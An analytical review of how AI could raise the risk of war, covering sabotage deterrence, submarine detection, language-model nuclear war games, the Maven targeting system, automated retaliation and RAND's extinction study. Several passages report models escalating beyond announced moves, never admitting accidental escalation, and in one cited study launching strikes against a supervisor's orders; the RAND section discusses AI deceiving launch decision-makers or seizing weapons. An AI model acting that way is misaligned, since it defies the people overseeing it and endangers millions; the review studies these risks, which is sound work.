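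Specialists disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Patell and Guest count Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely. They count Burdette and Demelash, in the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, among those who think it least likely.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states can use the threat of attack to prevent a race. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made a bid for superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres or their power supplies. If every state believed the threat, none would make the bid. They also propose that states build large data centres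 far from cities, to limit the damage if a bid did lead to an attack.

The bargaining example shows why sabotage is both appealing and dangerous. Suppose the follower would lose 5 points by sabotage instead of the 15 it would lose by war, and that sabotage restores the even split if it works and provokes no retaliation. The follower would prefer sabotage to war if it had at least a two in three chance of working, but would prefer it to doing nothing even if the chance were only one in six. Attacks that do the attacker little harm could therefore replace some wars while making attacks in general much more common.

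One objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. A dangerous training run may look like any other, unlike a nuclear test, which shakes the ground. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rivals may also mistake a company's product launch for a government's bid for dominance. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

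Targets may also be hard to find or destroy. A state can hide its data centres, bury them or disconnect them from outside networks, and engineers can copy a trained model to another site. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the arrangement would depend on threats to fire missiles, which would be far less stable.

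The most serious problem with deterrence by sabotage is the risk of retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction, a state strikes only if it is attacked, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires it to attack first, based on an uncertain estimate, and rely on the victim to accept the loss. The victim might not even know who was responsible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on the proposal, rejects a world in which great powers threaten each other over AI and recommends restraint and resilience instead.

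Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and agreed rules would make the threats safer. This is a fair defence of discussing red lines in advance, but a weaker one of relying on the threats, because rules clear enough to prevent a war would require both sides to agree on what a dangerous project looks like.

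### What a disarming attack would take

A rival's lead in AI would be much less frightening to a state that could still destroy the rival's cities. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would have to undermine this ability before it gave anyone a decisive military advantage.

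When AI systems were much weaker than today's, Lohn and Geist (2018) warned in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controlled a nuclear weapon. Geist later studied the problem in more detail and concluded in a 2023 book that AI was unlikely to make a disarming strike possible, partly because combining the readings of many sensors becomes unmanageable when the enemy uses enough decoys.

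Fearon reached a similar conclusion in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks carrying missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse them under real conditions.

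Having several missile submarines at sea protects a country because an attacker is much less likely to sink all of them than any given one. Suppose a country has ten at sea and an attacker has the same independent chance of sinking each. If that chance is 50%, the chance of sinking all ten is about 1 in 1,000. At 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is only 60%. The attacker's odds would be better if a single discovery, such as a flaw common to every submarine, exposed them all at once.

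### Whether the oceans are becoming transparent

The best recent evidence suggests that submarines will stay hidden. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI would improve detection, by picking out a submarine's sound from the noise that underwater microphones record. He considers the gains incremental and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

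The size of the ocean helps to explain why. Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of it. The number of sensors needed to cover an area falls with the square of their range. For 30 million square kilometres, ignoring overlaps, the totals are roughly:

| Range of each sensor | Sensors needed |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 95,000 |
| 20 km | 24,000 |
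| 100 km | 950 |

If AI doubled the range, an attacker would still need 24,000 sensors, and would have to maintain them and send their data home during a war. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming seas are making the task harder by shrinking the range at which sound reveals a submarine in most of the areas studied. However, Stefanick assumes that submarines get out to sea safely, and an attacker could avoid some of this work by following them from port.

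Others expect missile submarines to lose their hiding places. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that keeping these submarines hidden might become impossible. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, argues that AI and networks of sensors are already making the ocean transparent, and Asia Times reports that he expects it to become so in the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a new system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Two analysts at a British defence institute replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors, and probably a lot of data on the sounds of particular submarines.

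Sanchez's conclusion deserves more weight because he compared the technologies one by one, while the Chinese figure describes a system that may not have been built. Even if the figure were right, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten submarines survived. But Sanchez is forecasting several decades ahead while AI is speeding up research, so his conclusion could prove wrong.

His conclusion is also less reassuring for some countries, such as China, whose submarines are easier to find before they reach deep water. The German broadcaster DW points out that control of Taiwan would give them direct access to deep water, so a fear of losing its second strike could give China another reason to want the island.

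### Missile defence and command systems

AI might also help a country shoot down enemy missiles that survive its first strike. In January 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a plan to expand American air and missile defences. If an enemy fired 1,000 warheads, a defence that stopped 95% of them would still let through 50, enough to destroy many cities. Fearon thinks an enemy could defeat even a much better defence with decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably. An enemy could also smuggle bombs into the country.

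Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as alternatives, but a leader might hope to combine them. If a first strike left the enemy with 20 warheads, a defence with a 95% chance of stopping each one would have a 36% chance of stopping them all. That is still a terrible gamble, but having either capability makes the other look more useful.

A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might block the order to retaliate. Countries already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks, and could isolate it further. Fearon adds that the damage would probably be temporary. Attackers could also use physical weapons. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons with AI-planned targets could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response. It says India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025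 conflict with Pakistan.

### Why a mistaken fear is still dangerous

Leaders act on what they believe, so they can start a war because of an AI capability that doesn't exist. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 points if the enemy strikes first, 90 if it strikes first and the enemy retaliates, and none if neither side strikes. Striking first would make sense only if it thought an enemy attack was more than 90% likely. If its advisers convince it that AI can find most of the enemy's missiles, it may expect to lose only 30 points by striking first. It would then strike if it thought an attack was more than 30% likely, even if the advisers were wrong.

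The other side can work this out too. It may put its missiles on alert, or plan to launch them as soon as a warning arrives, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. Those preparations look like the start of an attack, so they make the first government think an attack is more likely. Fearon disagrees with Rendall and colleagues about how much AI could affect nuclear deterrence, but both take this danger in a crisis seriously. Fearon thinks it is more likely than a planned attack in peacetime.

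Some ways to restore deterrence are themselves dangerous. Fearon suggests that a country worried about hacking could program its missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, but then nobody could redirect them. A country could also hide a bomb near a foreign port, but the bomb would be hard to guard, and the country would struggle to explain it if someone found it.

Specialists seem less worried about submarines than this reasoning would suggest. In the 2024 survey, easier detection of missile submarines did not change the median forecast of catastrophe, so at least half of respondents expected no increase. They may have thought that detecting a submarine is much easier than sinking a whole fleet, or that states would adapt. The result is evidence against treating every advance in sonar as a crisis. It is weaker evidence about a sudden breakthrough that threatened submarines,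 mobile missiles and command systems together, and a minority of respondents may have been worried without affecting the median.

### How fast AI would have to advance

States will adapt in time if their answer to a new threat is ready before the threat is. The time they need is the delay before they notice it plus the time it takes to respond. Suppose an attacker would need ten years to build a network that could find submarines, and its rival would notice after two years and take five more to respond:

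| Illustrative case | Attacker ready | Rival ready |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 10 years | 7 years |
| AI makes both ten times faster | 1 year | About 8 months |
| AI makes only the attacker ten times faster | 1 year | 7 years |

Some researchers take the possibility of a tenfold acceleration seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's technological progress in a decade. But the table shows that speed alone doesn't prevent adaptation. One side would also have to get most of the benefit, or keep its work secret for most of the year.

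Even then, the rival would have quicker options than building a new fleet. It could send more submarines to sea, keep bombers in the air or put out decoys, probably within months. To defeat these measures too, the attacker would have to go from an idea to a working force in well under a year. That seems very unlikely for anything that needs thousands of sensors or interceptors. Factories take time to build, and Perry World House's researchers expect armed forces to take years to absorb new AI. But adaptation has been slow in the past. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia did not unveil Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can avoid such defences, until 2018.

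Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. An AI system that found a way into a command network could use it the same day, and the victim might not notice until it tried to send an order. But engineers could eventually restore the network, so the attacker would have to find and destroy the victim's submarines and missiles before then.

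## What AI advice and automation do to decisions in a crisis

AI could escalate a war between nuclear powers even if it played no part in starting it. People now decide whether to take each step towards an attack on cities. AI could change those decisions by launching weapons itself, by recommending what to do, or by filtering what leaders see. The chance of taking every step is the product of the chances of taking each one, so small changes at each step can have a large combined effect. If AI made each of five steps 25% more likely, the chance of taking all five would roughly triple (1.25^5 ≈ 3.1), while making each step 20% less likely would cut it to about a third.

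### What governments have promised

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; Israel and North Korea have not said so. The United States and China also agreed in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

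These promises cover little beyond the launch decision, so a president could keep all of them and still order a launch because of an AI system's mistake. Herbert Lin, an American specialist in security technology, asks what being "in the loop" means if the president learns about a crisis only from screens that an AI model controls. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) also asks whether a human has to assess the early warning data and recommend the targets. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss the agreement with China as only a starting point.

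### Payne's 21 crises

Most of the evidence on what AI would advise comes from war games played by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The two countries were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

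On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced what they intended to do. They then acted at the same moment, and the action didn't have to match the announcement. They chose from 30 options, which Payne had ranked with numbers that the models couldn't see:

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from surrender to a symbolic gesture |
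| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion and threats |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | Further nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities |

The models behaved quite differently. The percentages below are shares of each model's 14 appearances, two of which were in the game against itself.

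| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in 12 games against other models | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but once it was making nuclear moves, it went further than it had announced more than half the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down on the turn after a nuclear move only 25% of the time.

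The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities counted for little until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one to make their threats count. The score ignored how many people died. A model that never conceded may have been playing sensibly under these rules, so its refusal to concede does not necessarily mean it would give a president bad advice.

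### What 95% and 86% measure

Press accounts disagree about what the study's best-known figure, 95%, measures. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), an announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, reports that AI made nuclear threats in 95% of the simulated crises. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that AI used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

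The paper gives the 95% figure twice, once for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and once for games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher. The second count includes the threats at 850 and 950, which don't involve using a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a player threatened cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three different games and nobody used one later in any of them, nuclear weapons would still have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%.

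Counting the games that included nuclear use also makes it look more routine than it was. The two sides made 658 moves over 329 turns. Payne lists 28 moves at 450 or above before the final turn of a game. Even if all 42 final moves were also that high, the total would be 70, or 11% of all moves.

The 86% is the share of games with an accident, and the software created these accidents at random. Whenever a player chose a move at 125 or above, the software had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance depended on how high the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. Games averaged about 13 such moves, and at 15% each, the chance of at least one accident in 13 moves is 88%. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of how often AI makes mistakes. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) in two games, both times because the software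 replaced a lower move it had chosen, 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Only Gemini chose 1,000 deliberately, in one game.

After an accident in the game, the model responsible was told that the escalation was unintended and invited to consider saying so. No model ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy wrote back to Khrushchev that the stray U-2 had made a navigational error.

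### What deadlines did

GPT-5.2 changed more than the other models when a game had a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Appearances at 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest moves | 175 | 900 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed cautious while its opponents took territory. In one game with a deadline, mining rights would go to whichever side held more land after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that it would otherwise certainly lose, so it used a nuclear weapon and won.

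The deadline probably wasn't the only cause, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, Payne told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. In another, he told them that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. The mining game is the best evidence that the deadline itself had an effect, since losing meant economic decline rather than destruction, but he didn't run it without a deadline.

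Even so, this is probably his most useful result, because a government that tested GPT-5.2 only in the calmer games would have thought it almost too cautious to be dangerous.

### Other models and human players

Other models have escalated too, as Payne's did. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five earlier models run eight invented countries. All five escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common and nuclear strikes were rare. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and better reasoning didn't solve the problem.

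The models Rivera tested are now very old and, more importantly, none of these studies compared models' choices with what people would have done. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models were more aggressive than national-security experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

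The largest recent test is more reassuring about nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues at the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models to advise a named country in 76 nuclear crises. Each question offered the same five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in between 8% and 22% of answers.

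Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached 450 in all its deadline games for Payne, but almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues, whose questions had no opponent, no score and no second turn. So the setting seems to matter at least as much as the model. The two studies' overall results also differ, though much less than the headlines suggest. At least 41% of all moves in Payne's games were at 125 or above, while 8% to 23% of answers in the newer test chose a nuclear threat or strike.

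In the newer test, Jensen and colleagues found a different problem: the advice was unstable. They asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of these questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. An adviser who didn't like the first answer could therefore ask again and might get a different one.

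The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

### What the games can show about real advice

A model's behaviour in a game is weak evidence of the advice it would give a real president. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, which suggests that their recommendations don't reflect a settled preference.

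Real advice would also come from a model with its own instructions, documents and tools, and a person would decide whether to follow it. The effect on escalation depends on how persuasive the advice is. Suppose leaders on their own would escalate in 5% of crises. An AI adviser recommends escalation in 20% of crises, and leaders then escalate 15% of the time. In the other 80% they escalate 4% of the time. The total is:

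0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4% = 6.2%

That is about a quarter more than before, even though leaders usually rejected the aggressive advice. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closest to measuring them. In its experiment, West Point cadets and members of the public identified military targets with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were more likely to use the advice appropriately, apparently because of their training, though the experiment couldn't prove this. Identifying a target is also much simpler than deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

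The games can rule out some reassuring assumptions. A model that is cautious in one test may not be in another, and a model that never chooses a full nuclear attack may still readily threaten one.

### What leaders see

AI might do more harm through the information it gives leaders than through its advice. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could trigger a nuclear war by magnifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and giving leaders more information than they can process. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, adds in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that AI can produce deceptions faster than anyone can check them.

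The psychology behind this argument is fairly solid. Deterrence theory assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reviews decades of research that casts doubt on that. But it also recommends decision-support systems that allow for the limits of human thinking. If people judge badly under pressure, they might gain as much from a good system as they would lose from a bad one. Slovic goes further and suggests that nuclear wars may be inevitable unless governments eliminate the weapons. Any yearly risk of nuclear war that never falls towards zero would eventually lead to one, with or without AI, so this doesn't show how much risk AI adds.

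An incident from the Iran war shows how AI can mislead people who still make every decision themselves. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that this belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* adds that a language model had apparently combined secret intercepts with material from the internet. Aircraft carrying armed troops had already taken off when officials who were still looking for confirmation found the error, minutes before the operation was due to start.

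One of CNN's sources said the incident "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry would rather talk about imaginary disasters than this real one. The source may be exaggerating, since boarding a merchant ship would have been a serious provocation but far from a nuclear exchange. The check also worked, but it is worrying that the aircraft took off before anyone had finished it.

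Analysts also made mistakes like this before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming centre at Stanford University and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine too much.

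### Maven and the Minab school

The American military's Maven Smart System is the best real test of how AI affects the speed of decisions in a war. The software company Palantir built it to deal with information overload, which Slovic and Lin fear AI will worsen. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then identifies targets and recommends weapons. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

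With Maven's help, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. One of the targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, at least 123 of them children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but a wall had separated the two by about 2016. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

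People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation said that the White House had demanded an overwhelming attack, which cut the time for checking targets. They also said that the Pentagon had cut the staff who protect civilians, and that planners had relied too much on AI. Some of the planners expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for supplying the data or spotting flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Former military officials have also blamed people and old data, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says humans made the final decisions.

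These accounts are compatible. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school, and the error in the database existed before the war. But if planners believed Maven would catch old data and Palantir believed this was somebody else's job, nobody was checking for it. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that software could have helped.

A faster targeting process can make more mistakes in total even when each decision is more accurate. If a slow process hits 100 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes two mistakes a day. A faster one that hits 1,000 and gets 1% wrong makes ten. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but in a war with China or Russia, an outdated target label could lead to a missile strike on a base that now holds nuclear forces. The country attacked might well take this for the start of an attempt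 to destroy its nuclear arsenal.

### Whether better warning prevents mistakes

The strongest argument for using AI in a nuclear crisis is that it could stop a false alarm from starting a war. In October 1960, a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty because its signals were bouncing off the rising Moon. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and decided the alarm was false. The political scientist Nathan Orlando, however, treats both false alarms as reasons to keep people in charge, in an article summarised by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*.

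These false alarms are also reasons to want better machines. A modern system could compare several kinds of sensor, recognise the Moon, and apply Petrov's reasoning by checking whether an apparent attack looked like one that any government would launch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, but warn that if used badly it could make warning systems harder to understand and leave leaders with fewer options.

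The benefit depends on whether people's trust grows faster than the machine's accuracy. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the system always detects one:

| Illustrative warning system | Older | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm per day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average time between false alarms | 2.7 years | 274 years |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1% | 50% |

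The improved system has a hundred times fewer false alarms, but half of its alarms are still false. If officers used to act on one false alarm in 1,000 and now act on one in ten, the risk of a mistaken launch is unchanged. Such a huge increase in trust seems unlikely, so better warning probably reduces the danger overall. But officers who had never seen the system make a mistake would find it very hard to doubt an alarm, and might have little time to question it. A Cold War missile could reach its target in under 30 minutes, and Orlando thinks newer weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes.

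In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) worry that the next officer in Petrov's position will trust the machine. They also worry about hackers and about systems that act too quickly for anyone to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Unlike a fall in share prices, a missile strike on a city caused by a similar mistake could not be reversed.

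### Automated threats

A government might still hand the launch decision to a machine, because this could make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would also destroy the country making the threat. A rival may expect a leader, but not a machine, to back down at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments and, in Payne's summary, found that threats backed by automated launch systems may be more credible precisely because they reduce human control. People answering a survey aren't leaders in a crisis, but the finding fits the theory and gives governments a motive to break their promises.

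The motive to automate retaliation is strongest for a state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. ChinaTalk's guests argue that Russia still needs such a system and that the United States doesn't.

A simple example shows what automation would have to achieve to be worth the risk. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance each year of defying a threat, and a human leader would carry it out 5% of the time. That gives a 0.5% chance of nuclear war per year. If a machine would carry out the threat 90% of the time, the rival might defy it only once in 500 years:

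0.2% × 90% = 0.18%

Automation apparently cuts the risk by almost two-thirds, but a machine that launched on every warning would cancel that gain by also launching on false alarms. Even the improved warning system has a false alarm every 274 years, which adds a risk of about 0.36% a year. With the older system, the machine would probably start a war within a few years. A machine that waited for nuclear explosions on its own country's territory would make far fewer mistakes, but it couldn't back up a threat to launch in response to anything less than a nuclear attack.

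## Whether AI brings weapons deadlier than nuclear ones

AI could also make wars deadlier by giving states new weapons. In the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled, each warhead killed about 80,000 people directly, and 5.3 billion people then ran out of food. A new weapon would add most to the risk if it could kill on that scale more cheaply, or reach countries that a nuclear war would spare.

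The main candidates are engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons (which pick and attack targets without a human operator) and weapons that nobody has invented yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists all of these among the ways AI could make war more destructive, along with nanotechnology and weapons in space. The two that people can already describe compare with nuclear weapons roughly as follows:

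| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Any city in missile range, then famine if enough soot rises | Anywhere people travel | As far as someone can carry or launch them |
| Cost | High | Possibly low, even for a huge death toll | Low for each weapon, but rises with the death toll |
| Speed | Hours, then years of famine | Weeks to months | Depends on the number in stock |
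| Spread beyond the battlefield | Fallout and cooling | Likely, including back to the attacker | Only where someone sends them |
| Ways to stop them | Very few after launch | Isolation, vaccines and treatment | Shelter, jamming and interceptors |
| Tracing the attacker | Usually easy | Often hard | Usually possible from wreckage |

The table leaves out weapons nobody has invented, because their entries would be guesswork. The most important difference in the table is that a pathogen copies itself. The death toll from drones or warheads depends on how many the attacker built, but a disease can keep spreading after the attacker has surrendered.

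### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether a hostile AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate, leaving aside whether it would try to. They did not consider lesser disasters, including the collapse of society.

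The RAND team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could seize control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". Even if all 12,000 or so warheads exploded, they could not irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

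This finding concerns only whether anyone would survive. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) points out that RAND considered deception and unauthorised control serious risks. So RAND's study isn't evidence that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war, or that civilisation would survive one.

RAND was less reassuring about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. To cause extinction, the attacker would then mainly have to find and destroy communities that had cut themselves off. The team could not tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. It also concluded that a huge release of powerful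 greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear how AI would help.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as its goal, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid detection, and a way to keep running without people. A government at war already has human help and physical systems. But its leaders want to survive and win, and its forces would stop working long before they had killed everyone. This reasoning suggests that a state is very unlikely to cause extinction deliberately. It helps much less in judging the risk of a war that ends civilisation, because leaders could cause such a war without intending to.

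The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objected that a more intelligent AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods people already know. It also argued that an attacker can take control without killing many people. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. Once in control, an attacker could kill the rest of the population later by any method.

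A reader who defended RAND replied that the critics should name a method it had missed. The request seems fair, but failing to meet it doesn't prove RAND right, because a list of known methods can't set an upper limit on the danger from unknown ones. Without an example, though, it is hard to say whether unknown methods add a risk of one in ten or one in a million.

RAND noted that an attacker could combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic. The pathogen would then not need to be nearly as lethal. Such a combination may be most likely in a war between states that have both nuclear and biological weapons.

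### Biological weapons and the novice trial

Natural diseases can do great damage, but most fall far short of ending civilisation. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, according to research ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. He also describes a scenario in which a pandemic ends civilisation by disrupting food, water, power and policing, which could happen at a death rate far below 90%.

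Estimates for engineered pathogens vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2017 study that called the chance of extinction "extremely low", and Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century. Ord's figure is more than 600 times the 0.005% that Clare assumed for biological weapons in a war. Part of the gap arises because Ord's estimate isn't limited to wars, but the rest reflects disagreement about the risk.

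*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

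The difference was not significant, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. This is decent evidence against a huge benefit but weak evidence against a modest one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

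A trial of novices is a poor guide to a state programme. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants had to learn hands-on skills from scratch. A government can hire people with those skills and give them years to work. It is more likely to lack the few specialists who could design something new and judge whether it would work. Experts can also get more out of AI, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI models do so well in written biology tests but helped beginners so little in the laboratory. They also warn against treating their result as a worst case, because AI keeps improving.

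### Anthropic's two thresholds

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. CB-2 is much closer to the situation of a state programme.

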